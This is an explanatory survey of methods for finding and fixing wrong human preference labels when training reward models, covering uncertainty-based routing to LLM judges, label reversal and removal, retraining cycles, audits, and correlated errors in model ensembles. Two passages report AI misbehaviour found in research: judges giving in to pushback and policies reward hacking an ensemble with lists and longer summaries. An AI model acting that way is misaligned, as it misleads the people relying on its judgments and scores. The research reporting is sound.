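A language model can reason about two replies before choosing between them, which makes it slower than a reward model but often more accurate. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a small reward model for most comparisons and sent only the uncertain ones to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Their reward model reads both replies together and estimates the difference in quality. It has a special output layer that also measures how unfamiliar the pair is:

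$$u = \sqrt{1 + c\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that represents the pair, and $c$ is a scaling constant. The matrix $\Sigma$, calculated from the training pairs, makes $u$ larger the less a pair resembles them. The score never falls below 1. A single model can compute it in one pass, so this method doesn't need an ensemble.

The researchers trained the reward model on 6,766 preference pairs and tested it on two benchmarks. To see whether the uncertainty score helped, they compared choosing pairs for the judge by that score with choosing the same number at random.

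| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Having the judge decide every pair raised accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3% on RewardBench and from 68.0% to 88.1% on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, sending the judge only the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs therefore gave most of the possible improvement. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones. On RM-Bench, it took 3,007 seconds for the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs, 2,615 seconds for the same number of random pairs, and 5,642 seconds for all pairs.

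The benefits were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a chatbot. On the Arena-Hard test, the chatbot's win rate was 28.1% with no judge, 28.5% with 17.5% of comparisons sent to the judge at random, and 29.8% with 18.3% sent based on uncertainty. On another test, random routing did slightly better than uncertainty-based routing in one of three settings.

Xu and colleagues deliberately left close calls out of the uncertainty score. If two replies are about equally good, a stronger judge would add little. In the four-label example, this favours sending label C to a judge, because the models disagree about it, and keeping label D, which all five models score as a close call. Label B needs a different rule. The models' uncertainty about that pair is low, so a router based on uncertainty would not send it to the judge, even though the models' scores contradict the user's label.

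An AI judge can also predict a particular person's preferences poorly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model correctly predicted users' strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, even with notes about those users. That is just below the break-even accuracy in the running example. A model trained on other users' preferences reached 72.8%.

Asking a second AI judge may add little. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same answer 82.0% of the time, but each matched the human answer only about 64 to 65% of the time. Many of the differences involved ties, but two judges that agree with each other more than with people still don't provide independent confirmation.

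The judge should not see the user's answer or the ensemble's prediction. Wu asked AI judges to compare two replies, then told them the other reply was much better and they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. These were older models, but hiding the earlier answers takes no extra work.

### Correcting labels without a re-check

The cheapest way to re-check a flagged label is to use the reward models' own prediction, but this works badly for labels with a high spread. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compared the average prediction of five models with the answers of an artificial judge that defined the right choice. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth of pairs with the lowest variance, but on only 59.4% of the tenth with the highest. A developer who replaced high-spread labels with the ensemble's prediction would get about two in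 five of them wrong.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a more cautious method for training simulated robots. The method measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a label and the prediction, which for a plain preference is $-\ln \ell$, where $\ell$ is the label likelihood. It keeps labels whose divergence is below a lower bound, reverses those above an upper bound, and leaves the rest out of that round of training.

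The lower bound comes from a simple argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$, so each one has a likelihood of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A reversed label then has a likelihood of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, and its divergence is at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

RIME uses the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update as $\rho$. It then raises the bound by a multiple of the standard deviation of the divergences, because new robot behaviour can make correct labels look unlikely. The multiple starts at 3 and gradually falls to 1. With $\rho = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of 0.4, RIME would at first keep labels with a likelihood above 0.12, and later only those above 0.26.

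The upper bound is much stricter. It is fixed at $3\ln 10$, so RIME reverses a label only if its likelihood is below 0.001. RIME would leave Label B, which has a mean agreement of 0.11, out of training but would not reverse it.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with 30% of the labels reversed at random. On a button-pressing task with a robot arm, the success rate was 80.0% with the full method, 51.4% without RIME's own label reversals and 35.1% without the lower bound. A rival method that drops up to 30% of all labels, choosing those with the highest loss, reached 74.1%. On a hammering task, RIME reached 58.5% and the rival 37.6%. Standard deviations between runs were 20 to 40 points.

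They also asked five students with no robotics training to give 100 labels for teaching a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, but the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips with RIME. This is encouraging, but it is only one task with very few annotators.

R3M, a method from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, neither drops nor reverses labels. It assumes that most labels are sound and a few are outliers. Each label $i$ gets its own correction $\delta_i$, which the method adds to the score difference between the chosen and rejected options:

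$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + \delta_i)}}$$

A positive correction explains an unlikely answer without changing the reward model. To stop the method from explaining away every label, the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda\delta_i$, so most corrections stay at zero. The best correction has an exact formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),\; 0\right\}$$

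If $\lambda = 0.6$, R3M applies a correction to any label with a likelihood below 0.4, raising that likelihood to exactly 0.4. In ordinary training, a label with a likelihood of 0.11 affects the scores with a weight of 0.89. R3M reduces this weight to 0.60. A wrong label therefore still does some harm, but the model can still learn from a correct label to which it assigns a low likelihood.

Bukharin and colleagues applied the idea to two human-labelled datasets, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train chatbots directly on the preferences. R3M gave positive corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. An AI judge then compared the trained chatbots with a model that had not been trained on preferences.

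| Training method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Drop doubtful labels, then train again | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Dropping labels worked slightly better on summaries but made the dialogue model worse, and it doubled the computation needed for training. R3M also helped in simulated robot tasks when the scripted annotator gave too much weight to the end of each clip. R3M's theoretical guarantee is narrower, because it holds only if the share of wrong labels shrinks as the dataset grows.

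### Removing labels or reversing them

PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark for comparing cleaning methods, covers 13 methods on four datasets. Five ways of finding doubtful labels each appear in two versions, one that removes the labels and one that reverses them. The table gives the average score of the finished chatbots for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
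|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six public reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six public reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Eight purpose-trained reward models, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Eight purpose-trained reward models, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
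| GPT-4o as judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep a diverse set of prompts, ignore the labels | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing labels beat reversing them in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Removal by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that improved the average score on all four datasets.

To find out why reversal did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Both replies were often generic or invented, so swapping the labels couldn't help. Some of the rejected labels were correct, so reversing them introduced errors.

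RIME's reversals probably worked better because the errors in its main tests were reversed labels and every pair had a right answer. RIME also reversed a label only if its likelihood was below 0.001, whereas the majority vote reversed a label when at least four of six models rejected it. In *Secrets of RLHF*, the improvement from reversing low-scoring labels likewise came from labels that most of the evidence from the ten models contradicted.

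The scores in PrefCleanBench don't measure how many wrong labels each method found, and a better chatbot doesn't necessarily mean better error detection. The method in the last row of the table selects prompts by topic without using the labels, but it improved the score on three of the four datasets.

In the example, removing all 152 flagged labels would give a lower error rate than re-checking them, but it would also discard 92 correct labels, many of them on difficult pairs. Removal would leave 20 errors among 848 labels, or 2.4%, while re-checking with 95% accuracy would leave 28 among 1,000, or 2.8%. A developer can keep more of the difficult pairs by letting re-checkers answer "can't tell" and removing only the labels they can't settle.

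## Retraining on verified labels

If re-checks are 95% accurate, re-checking the 152 flagged labels in the running example cuts errors from 80 to 28. The developer can then retrain the ensemble on the improved labels and use it to check the next batch. One round of this cycle has six steps.

1. Score the new labels with the current ensemble.
2. Flag the labels that fail the acceptance check.
3. Re-check the flagged labels.
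4. Add the verified labels to the training data, usually together with the accepted ones.
5. Retrain every model in the ensemble.
6. Score the next labels, leaving out any that the new models trained on and may have memorised.

Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding verified answers to the training data for their driving system's ensemble and retraining it. They expect this could make the ensemble more accurate and better at finding errors, but they didn't measure detection before and after. Retraining their three small networks would take little compute. The available measurements come from language-model projects, which mostly report the reward model's accuracy instead of the detection rate.

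### How verified labels could improve detection

Wrong training labels pull the reward models' likelihoods towards 0.5, and retraining on corrected labels partly reverses this. If 8% of the training labels are wrong at random, the likelihood of a correct label falls from 0.95 to about 0.88, and the likelihood of the same label reversed is 0.12. Cutting the errors to 2.8% changes these values to 0.92 and 0.08. With a mean threshold of 0.9, the check would flag the correct label before retraining and accept it afterwards. It would flag the reversed label both times, so the immediate benefit is fewer false flags.

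The benefit can be larger when errors cluster on one kind of pair. If most labels on pairs involving an unfamiliar grip are wrong, correcting enough of them can reverse the models' prediction, and the check then catches errors it used to miss.

Verified labels also add information where the models disagreed. If two models give clip A a 95% chance of being preferred and two give it 5%, a verified label for A hardly changes the first two, but the loss gradient with respect to the predicted reward difference is 19 times as large for the other two. After several such labels, all four models should make similar predictions for similar pairs.

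Retraining only works if the labels on difficult pairs are reliable. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) sorted chatbot comparisons by the average and variance of their loss during training. Reward models trained on comparisons with a high or unstable loss led to poor chatbots. A reward model trained only on comparisons with a low, stable loss led to a better chatbot than one trained on the full dataset. The experiment shows the harm from unreliable labels on difficult pairs, but it used the original labels, so it doesn't show how much verified ones would help.

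Confirming a label can also have little effect on retraining. In the running example, 90 of the 152 re-checked labels keep their original answer. If the ensemble has already trained on those 90, adding them again has no effect unless the developer gives them extra weight. All 152 add information if the ensemble has not trained on any of them.

### Designing a fair before-and-after test

An improvement after retraining could come from verification, more data or changed thresholds. To separate these causes, the developer should score the same set of mislabeled pairs before and after retraining, and keep those pairs out of both the training data and the re-checks.

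The thresholds need re-tuning because retraining changes the likelihoods. One simple way to compare the original and retrained ensembles is to tune both to the same false-flag rate, say 10%, and measure their detection rates on fresh answers. Random reversals leave little room for improvement at that rate, so the test set should also include errors on close pairs and real human errors.

The developer also needs control ensembles that get just as many extra labels without verification.

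| Ensemble | Extra pairs | Labels on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 152 flagged pairs | Re-checked |
| First control | The same 152 pairs | Original |
| Second control | 152 random new pairs | Original |

The difference between the verified ensemble and the first control is the effect of verification, and the difference between the two controls is the effect of choosing flagged pairs. All the ensembles should be the same size, and the developer should train each one several times, since random starts alone can change the result.

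Small tests can easily mislead. Suppose the test set has 80 errors, and the retrained ensemble catches 9 that the old one missed but misses 3 that the old one caught. The detection rate rises from 75% to 82.5%. If retraining made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time.

### RLTHF: finding errors in AI-made labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a similar cycle on AI-generated labels in *RLTHF*. In their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, a language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, and people correct a small share of the labels. Xu and colleagues use the cycle to find the AI's mistakes and treat the human answers as correct.

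RLTHF uses one reward model, so it has no spread between models. It trains the model on the AI's labels, scores the same pairs, and subtracts the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score. Sorting these differences from highest to lowest gives a falling curve. At the left end, the reward model scores the reply the AI chose far above the other, and at the right end it scores the rejected reply higher.

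The method looks for two bends in this curve. Labels to the left of the first bend, the "elbow", are mostly right, while those to the right of the second, the "knee", are much less reliable. A third point, the "reflection point", is at the elbow's score difference with the sign reversed. If the elbow is at 3, which corresponds to a label likelihood of 95%, the reflection point is at −3, or 5%. RLTHF automatically reverses the labels beyond the reflection point, and people start labelling from there.

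The next reward model trains on the human labels and on AI labels from the left part of the curve. By default, each human label appears four times. The back-off ratio controls how far to the left of the knee the selection of AI labels stops. It starts at 60% and falls to 10% in later rounds, when more of the labels are right. The new model then scores all the pairs again, which produces a new curve and a new set of pairs for people to label.

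In the first round, the share of correct AI labels fell from left to right along the curve. After five rounds on HH-RLHF, both the curve and the share of correct labels along it closely matched those from full human labelling.

Running the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset gave the best results for the effort. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. In total, they labelled 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of a collection of Reddit summaries (about 6,500 pairs). Accuracy on separate test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. Each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for dialogue, and 5.3 times as much for summaries.

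Another experiment removed parts of the method. It started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini and ran for five rounds.

| Version | Accuracy, dialogue | Accuracy, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Adding targeted human labels barely helped when the doubtful AI labels stayed in the training data and each human label counted only once. A few thousand corrections probably had too little influence compared with a much larger number of uncorrected errors. A developer who adds verified labels to a noisy dataset should also consider removing or down-weighting the doubtful labels that nobody has checked.

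Xu and colleagues also compared labelling in several rounds with labelling the same number of pairs at once. By the fourth round, retraining between batches had improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points. Smaller batches had no clear further benefit, so they recommend splitting the work into about two batches to reduce computing and waiting time.

A single reward model that flags every label with a likelihood below 0.5 catches a reversed test label whenever it scores the right reply higher, so its detection rate for random reversals equals its accuracy. For dialogue, five rounds would raise that rate from 75.0% to 87.7% and cut the false-flag rate from 25.0% to 12.3%.

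These results probably overstate what retraining would achieve with real annotators. The "human" answers came from existing datasets, in which the team had first reversed the labels that contradicted a reward model. This step, which followed *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. It removed many of the disagreements between people and reward models, which are the cases a label check most needs to handle.

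The reversals seem to have corrected more labels than they spoiled. In dialogue, chatbots trained on the altered labels beat a baseline model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those trained on the original labels. For summaries, the rates were 60.2% and 59.4%.

### What human verification added in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues had annotators check a "gold" set of labels. The annotators used search engines and AI tools but made the final decisions themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set. In each cycle, the researchers trained the reward model on the silver set and used the gold set to find its mistakes.

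Each of the eight rounds began with a test of the reward model on the gold set. For every pair the model got wrong, the software retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a pool of unverified data. If the model gave the right answer a probability $p$ above 0.5, it retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide. The eight rounds produced about one million pairs in total.

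In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. The human-curated dataset was smaller than the unfiltered one, so extra data doesn't explain the gain. Giving the language models human-verified examples added 0.9 points compared with using the models alone.

Verification quality mattered a great deal. In a second experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

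| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| Notes on the task and what makes a good reply | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much too large to explain this way. A quick second label may add little to the training data even when a careful one helps considerably.

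In an early version of the dataset, adding uncurated data at a much larger scale (12 million pairs) didn't improve on the starting model either, while curated data kept raising the score. These experiments are good evidence that verification improves reward models, but they don't measure whether the improved models catch more wrong labels. The team also couldn't repeat the detailed comparison over all eight rounds, because each round depends on the previous one and annotation is slow.

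### Two reward models that screen each other's data

The method in *Two Minds Better Than One* needs no human verification. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models at the same time. In each batch, each model selects the labels it rates most likely, and the other model trains on them. If the developer expects 20% of the labels to be wrong, each model selects 80% of them. Training also moves from easy pairs to difficult ones, which helps keep the two models at a similar level.

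The two models exchange selections because a model that chooses its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes, which the other model may not share. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, after training on HH-RLHF with some labels randomly reversed.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary reward model | Mutual screening |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
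| 40% | 64.4% | 74.4% |

On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, the gain was smaller, at 4.3 points with no added errors and 1.1 points with 40% of labels reversed. Mutual screening also beat a version in which each model selected its own training labels, which suggests that self-selection causes some harm. But both models learn from the same dataset, so they can still share a mistake that is common in it. The method also leaves out suspicious labels instead of correcting them, so correct labels on difficult pairs may never be used.

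### How the cycle can confirm its own mistakes

The same problem can affect a cycle that includes human re-checks. Suppose earlier annotators often overlooked water spilled at the start of a clip, so the ensemble learned to favour the clip with the neater finish. It gives that clip a mean likelihood of 0.8, with a small spread. New annotators label 100 such pairs and get 60 right. With a mean threshold of 0.6, the check accepts the 40 wrong labels and flags the 60 correct ones.

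If the developer retrains on the accepted labels while the flagged ones wait, every new label about these pairs trains the models to repeat the old mistake. The mean agreement for wrong answers rises, and the spread may shrink. Re-checking all 60 flagged labels with 95% accuracy leaves 57 correct labels and 43 wrong ones, which makes this group slightly worse than before the check. Counting each verified label four times, as in RLTHF, would help by putting about 81% of the weight on correct labels.

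A small spread therefore isn't evidence that the cycle is working. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained five small reward models on HH-RLHF, giving each a different 90% of the training data. The average spread of their predicted probabilities on test pairs was only 0.04, but the ensemble matched 66% of the human labels. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but the example shows that models can agree closely with each other while contradicting a third of the human labels.

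Repeated training without new human labels can also stall. In the RLTHF experiment with no human labels, five rounds of training on labels selected by earlier versions of the reward model raised its accuracy by less than one point.

One safeguard is a separate model trained only on verified labels. In one of their large-scale filters, Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data and with either the language models or the best current reward model. About five million pairs passed. In a label-checking cycle, the verified data for such a model should include some randomly chosen labels, because flagged labels alone are an unrepresentative sample.

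### Auditing the labels that pass

Re-checking only flagged labels can't reveal how many wrong labels the check accepts, so the developer also needs to re-check a random sample of accepted labels in every round. The table shows how this sample could distinguish two hypothetical cycles that look identical by the ensemble's own measures.

| Measurement | First round, both cycles | Third round, improving cycle | Third round, self-confirming cycle |
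|---|---|---|---|
| Average spread | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Labels flagged | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Errors in 200 audited labels | 5 | 3 | 16 |

The audit also helps estimate the detection rate for real errors. In the running example, the check accepts 848 labels and flags 60 wrong ones. If an audit finds 5 errors in 200 accepted labels, the accepted set contains about 21 errors, so the detection rate is about 74%. If it finds 16, the accepted set contains about 68 errors and the detection rate is about 47%. Both estimates are uncertain because the sample is small. Five errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of roughly 1% to 6%, and 16 with roughly 5% to 13%.

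The audit has to be more careful than an ordinary re-check because errors among accepted labels are rare. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would wrongly change about 10 of the 200 labels, when only 5 are actually wrong. Whenever the reviewer disagrees with the original label, a second reviewer should decide without seeing either answer. Reviewers who also overlook early spills would still miss the errors that result.

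For chatbots, the developer can also track whether the scores increasingly depend on a superficial feature such as reply length. In Wu's reversal experiments, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A similar rise over several rounds of retraining would be a reason to audit more labels.

When an audit finds an error, the developer can search the accepted labels for similar pairs, much as Liu and colleagues did with their reward model's mistakes. In the spill example, finding one wrong label in an audit could lead the developer to the other 39. The developer can then add the corrected labels to the training data, but the next audit needs a new random sample that the retrained models weren't trained on.

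## When the ensemble is wrong and the user is right

The acceptance check can flag a good answer for two reasons. The reward models may all make the same mistake, such as missing water spilled early in a clip. Or they may correctly predict what most people want, while this user wants something else. Better models would fix the shared mistake but would still flag this user's answers.

### Why a small spread is not evidence of truth

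Suppose each reward model $m$ gives a label the likelihood

$$\ell_m = \ell^* + b + \varepsilon_m$$

where $\ell^*$ is the likelihood that a faultless model would give, $b$ is an error common to the whole ensemble, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's own error. The spread depends only on the $\varepsilon_m$, because adding the same $b$ to every score doesn't change the standard deviation. If $\ell^*$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.5, five models might give 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. The wrong label then passes with a mean of 0.80 and a spread of 0.01. More models would only bring the mean closer to $\ell^* + b$.

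Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far errors overlap when language models judge pairs of replies. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is about as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. At that level, five judges are worth about two, and no number of them is worth three. Reward models are not the same as these judges, but many ensembles also differ only by seed.

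Judges can be accurate and still make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A more independent panel can also be less accurate. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier judges doubled the group's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the first three judges alone.

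*Helping or Herding?* is the most direct test of whether separate pretraining improves an ensemble of reward models. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They compared ensembles with separately pretrained members, ensembles with shared pretraining, and a single reward model. Each was used to pick the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with summaries from the original policy. The picks won 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

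Ensembles therefore reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores from a reward model's errors, but they didn't end it. After training against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, about half of a chatbot's replies contained lists, compared with only about 8% of replies in the preference data, preferred and rejected alike. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text, while a policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements. The researchers suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, to replies where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

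The same problem can arise when a label check scores replies from a newly trained policy. If a user prefers a plain paragraph to a pointless list, all five models may score the list higher with a small spread, and the user's label would look just like label B.

Pretraining can also influence which values a reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "what is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference persisted when the preference data and training settings were identical. The spread of an ensemble built on one base model would not show this bias, but the spread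 of one that mixed the two might. Mixing base models can't reveal a bias that comes from the preference labels, however.

### JuryProbe: when to check unanimous verdicts

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) look for shared errors in panels of three small language models that decide whether a factual claim is true. Before using a panel, they test it on claims they know to be false and record which ones each model accepts as true.

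JuryProbe then computes the average correlation between the judges' misses (the false claims they accept) and the false-consensus lift, which is the share of false claims that all three judges accept divided by the share expected if they erred independently. If each judge misses 40% of false claims, independent judges would all miss the same one 6.4% of the time. If all three miss 20% together, the lift is 3.1. JuryProbe treats a panel as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and a permutation test gives less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce so many unanimous misses. From then on, it sends every claim that a majority of the panel accepts, even unanimously, back to the same judges with a trusted reference text.

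The table shows the results for true claims that the researchers had falsified by changing a number or a name.

| Which claims get a second check | False claims accepted, changed numbers | False claims accepted, changed names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 11.9% |
| Only those on which the judges disagree | 20.1% | 3.5% |
| All that a majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 0% |

JuryProbe needed 50% to 62% fewer checks than a method that gave the judges a reference for every claim. But it never reconsidered rejected claims, so it accepted only 58% to 64% of true claims. These tests also used ideal references. When a simple search tool was used instead on scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from about 60% to about 30%.

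JuryProbe uses a calibration test to decide whether a panel is high-risk, and if it is, the method is equivalent to checking everything the panel accepts. On a set of self-contradictory claims, which the judges could usually reject without help, the test correctly did not flag the panel as high-risk. But Zhou and Lin don't claim that the test can certify a panel as safe on ordinary data.

A developer could run a similar test on an ensemble, using real human labeling mistakes. The share of mistakes that every model accepts would be more useful than the lift, because no spread limit can catch those mistakes. The lift would be a poor guide because the expected rate shrinks with every added model. If five models each accept 30% of the wrong labels, independent models would all accept the same one only 0.24% of the time, so a shared acceptance rate of 20% would give a lift of 82.

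If the rate is high only for one kind of pair, such as clips with an early spill, the developer can re-check all the labels of that kind and leave the rest to random audits. Re-checking works when evidence such as footage from a second camera can settle the question, but no reference text can settle whether a user should prefer finishing quickly to keeping the table dry.

### What people found in labels that reward models rejected

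*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the choices of eight highly ranked public reward models. None of the eight agreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed with it on another 18.7%. Low agreement was more common in the harmlessness part of the dataset (39%) than in the helpfulness part (21%).

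Three annotators then examined 40 pairs from each of four levels of support. They explained their choices and could answer that both replies were good or both bad. The table compares two groups of doubtful labels. In the first, no reward model supported the label and a majority of the annotators also rejected it. In the second, the three annotators often disagreed with each other.

| Source of the doubt | No model support, annotators also reject the label | Annotators disagree |
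|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 37% |
| Both replies harmful | 9% | 0% |
| Both replies wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 4% |

Mistakes were common where the models and the new annotators both disagreed with the label. For example, one label favoured a reply that advised a dog owner to ask the dog what it wanted for Christmas. Even in this group, about a third of the labels had some other problem. Plain mistakes were rare where people disagreed with one another. The samples are small, but they support treating mistakes, close calls and real disagreements separately.

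Yeh and colleagues cleaned the dataset by reversing the labels that no model supported, removing the low-support labels about harmlessness, where both replies were often bad, and keeping the low-support labels about helpfulness as probable differences of taste. A chatbot trained on the result won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original data. For new data, they suggest asking annotators to recheck a label if it conflicts with every reward model, and assigning extra annotators when the models disagree. They also recommend a "both are bad" option so that annotators don't have to invent a preference.

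### Reward models decide firmly where people split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied two chatbot datasets in which several people had compared the same replies. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

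| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
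| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The last row refers to mistakes by the chatbot, which annotators may miss or judge more or less severely. It doesn't include cases where annotators press the wrong button.

The researchers then tested whether reward models recognise such pairs. Ideally, a model would predict close to 50% where people split and a clear winner where they agree, but the predictions were similarly decisive for both. When the team used closeness to 50% to pick out the split pairs, Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Training on every annotator's answer instead of the majority's didn't help. These tests used single models, but an ensemble of them could easily agree on the majority's choice with a small spread.

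Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts two numbers for each reply: its average reward, $\mu$, and how much that reward varies between people, $\sigma$. The model looks for pairs with a low value of

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where $\lambda$ is a tuned weight. During training, a reward difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie. Suppose the average difference is 0.6 in favour of A. If it varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 58% will prefer A, 41% will call a tie and 1% will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, the shares are 52%, 19% and 29%. The first pair is a close call and the second divides people, although the average is the same.

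This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. Those scores are better than guessing but too low to rely on when deciding which users' labels to leave unchanged.

A developer can also build an ensemble to represent different opinions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained eight reward models so that the share favouring each reply would match the share of people who did. The ensemble matched people's votes better than any single model that always picks one winner could. If 30% of people prefer reply B, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09, while an ensemble with two of its eight members favouring B has an error of 0.0025. In this kind of ensemble, a large spread means people disagree, so a strict spread limit would flag the differences the developer wanted to keep.

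### How the check can wear down a minority user

Suppose 80% of users want the robot arm to keep the table dry and 20% want it to be fast. Each user labels 100 pairs of clips. In 60 of them, one clip is better by both standards. In the other 40, the slower clip keeps the table drier. The ensemble has learned the population's preferences perfectly, so on those 40 pairs it gives the slower clip a 0.8 likelihood of being preferred, with a small spread. The mean threshold is 0.6, and the check flags 5% of labels on the first 60 pairs.

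| User | Flags on 60 easy pairs | Flags on 40 pairs that divide users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a dry table | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wants speed | 3 | 40 | 43 |

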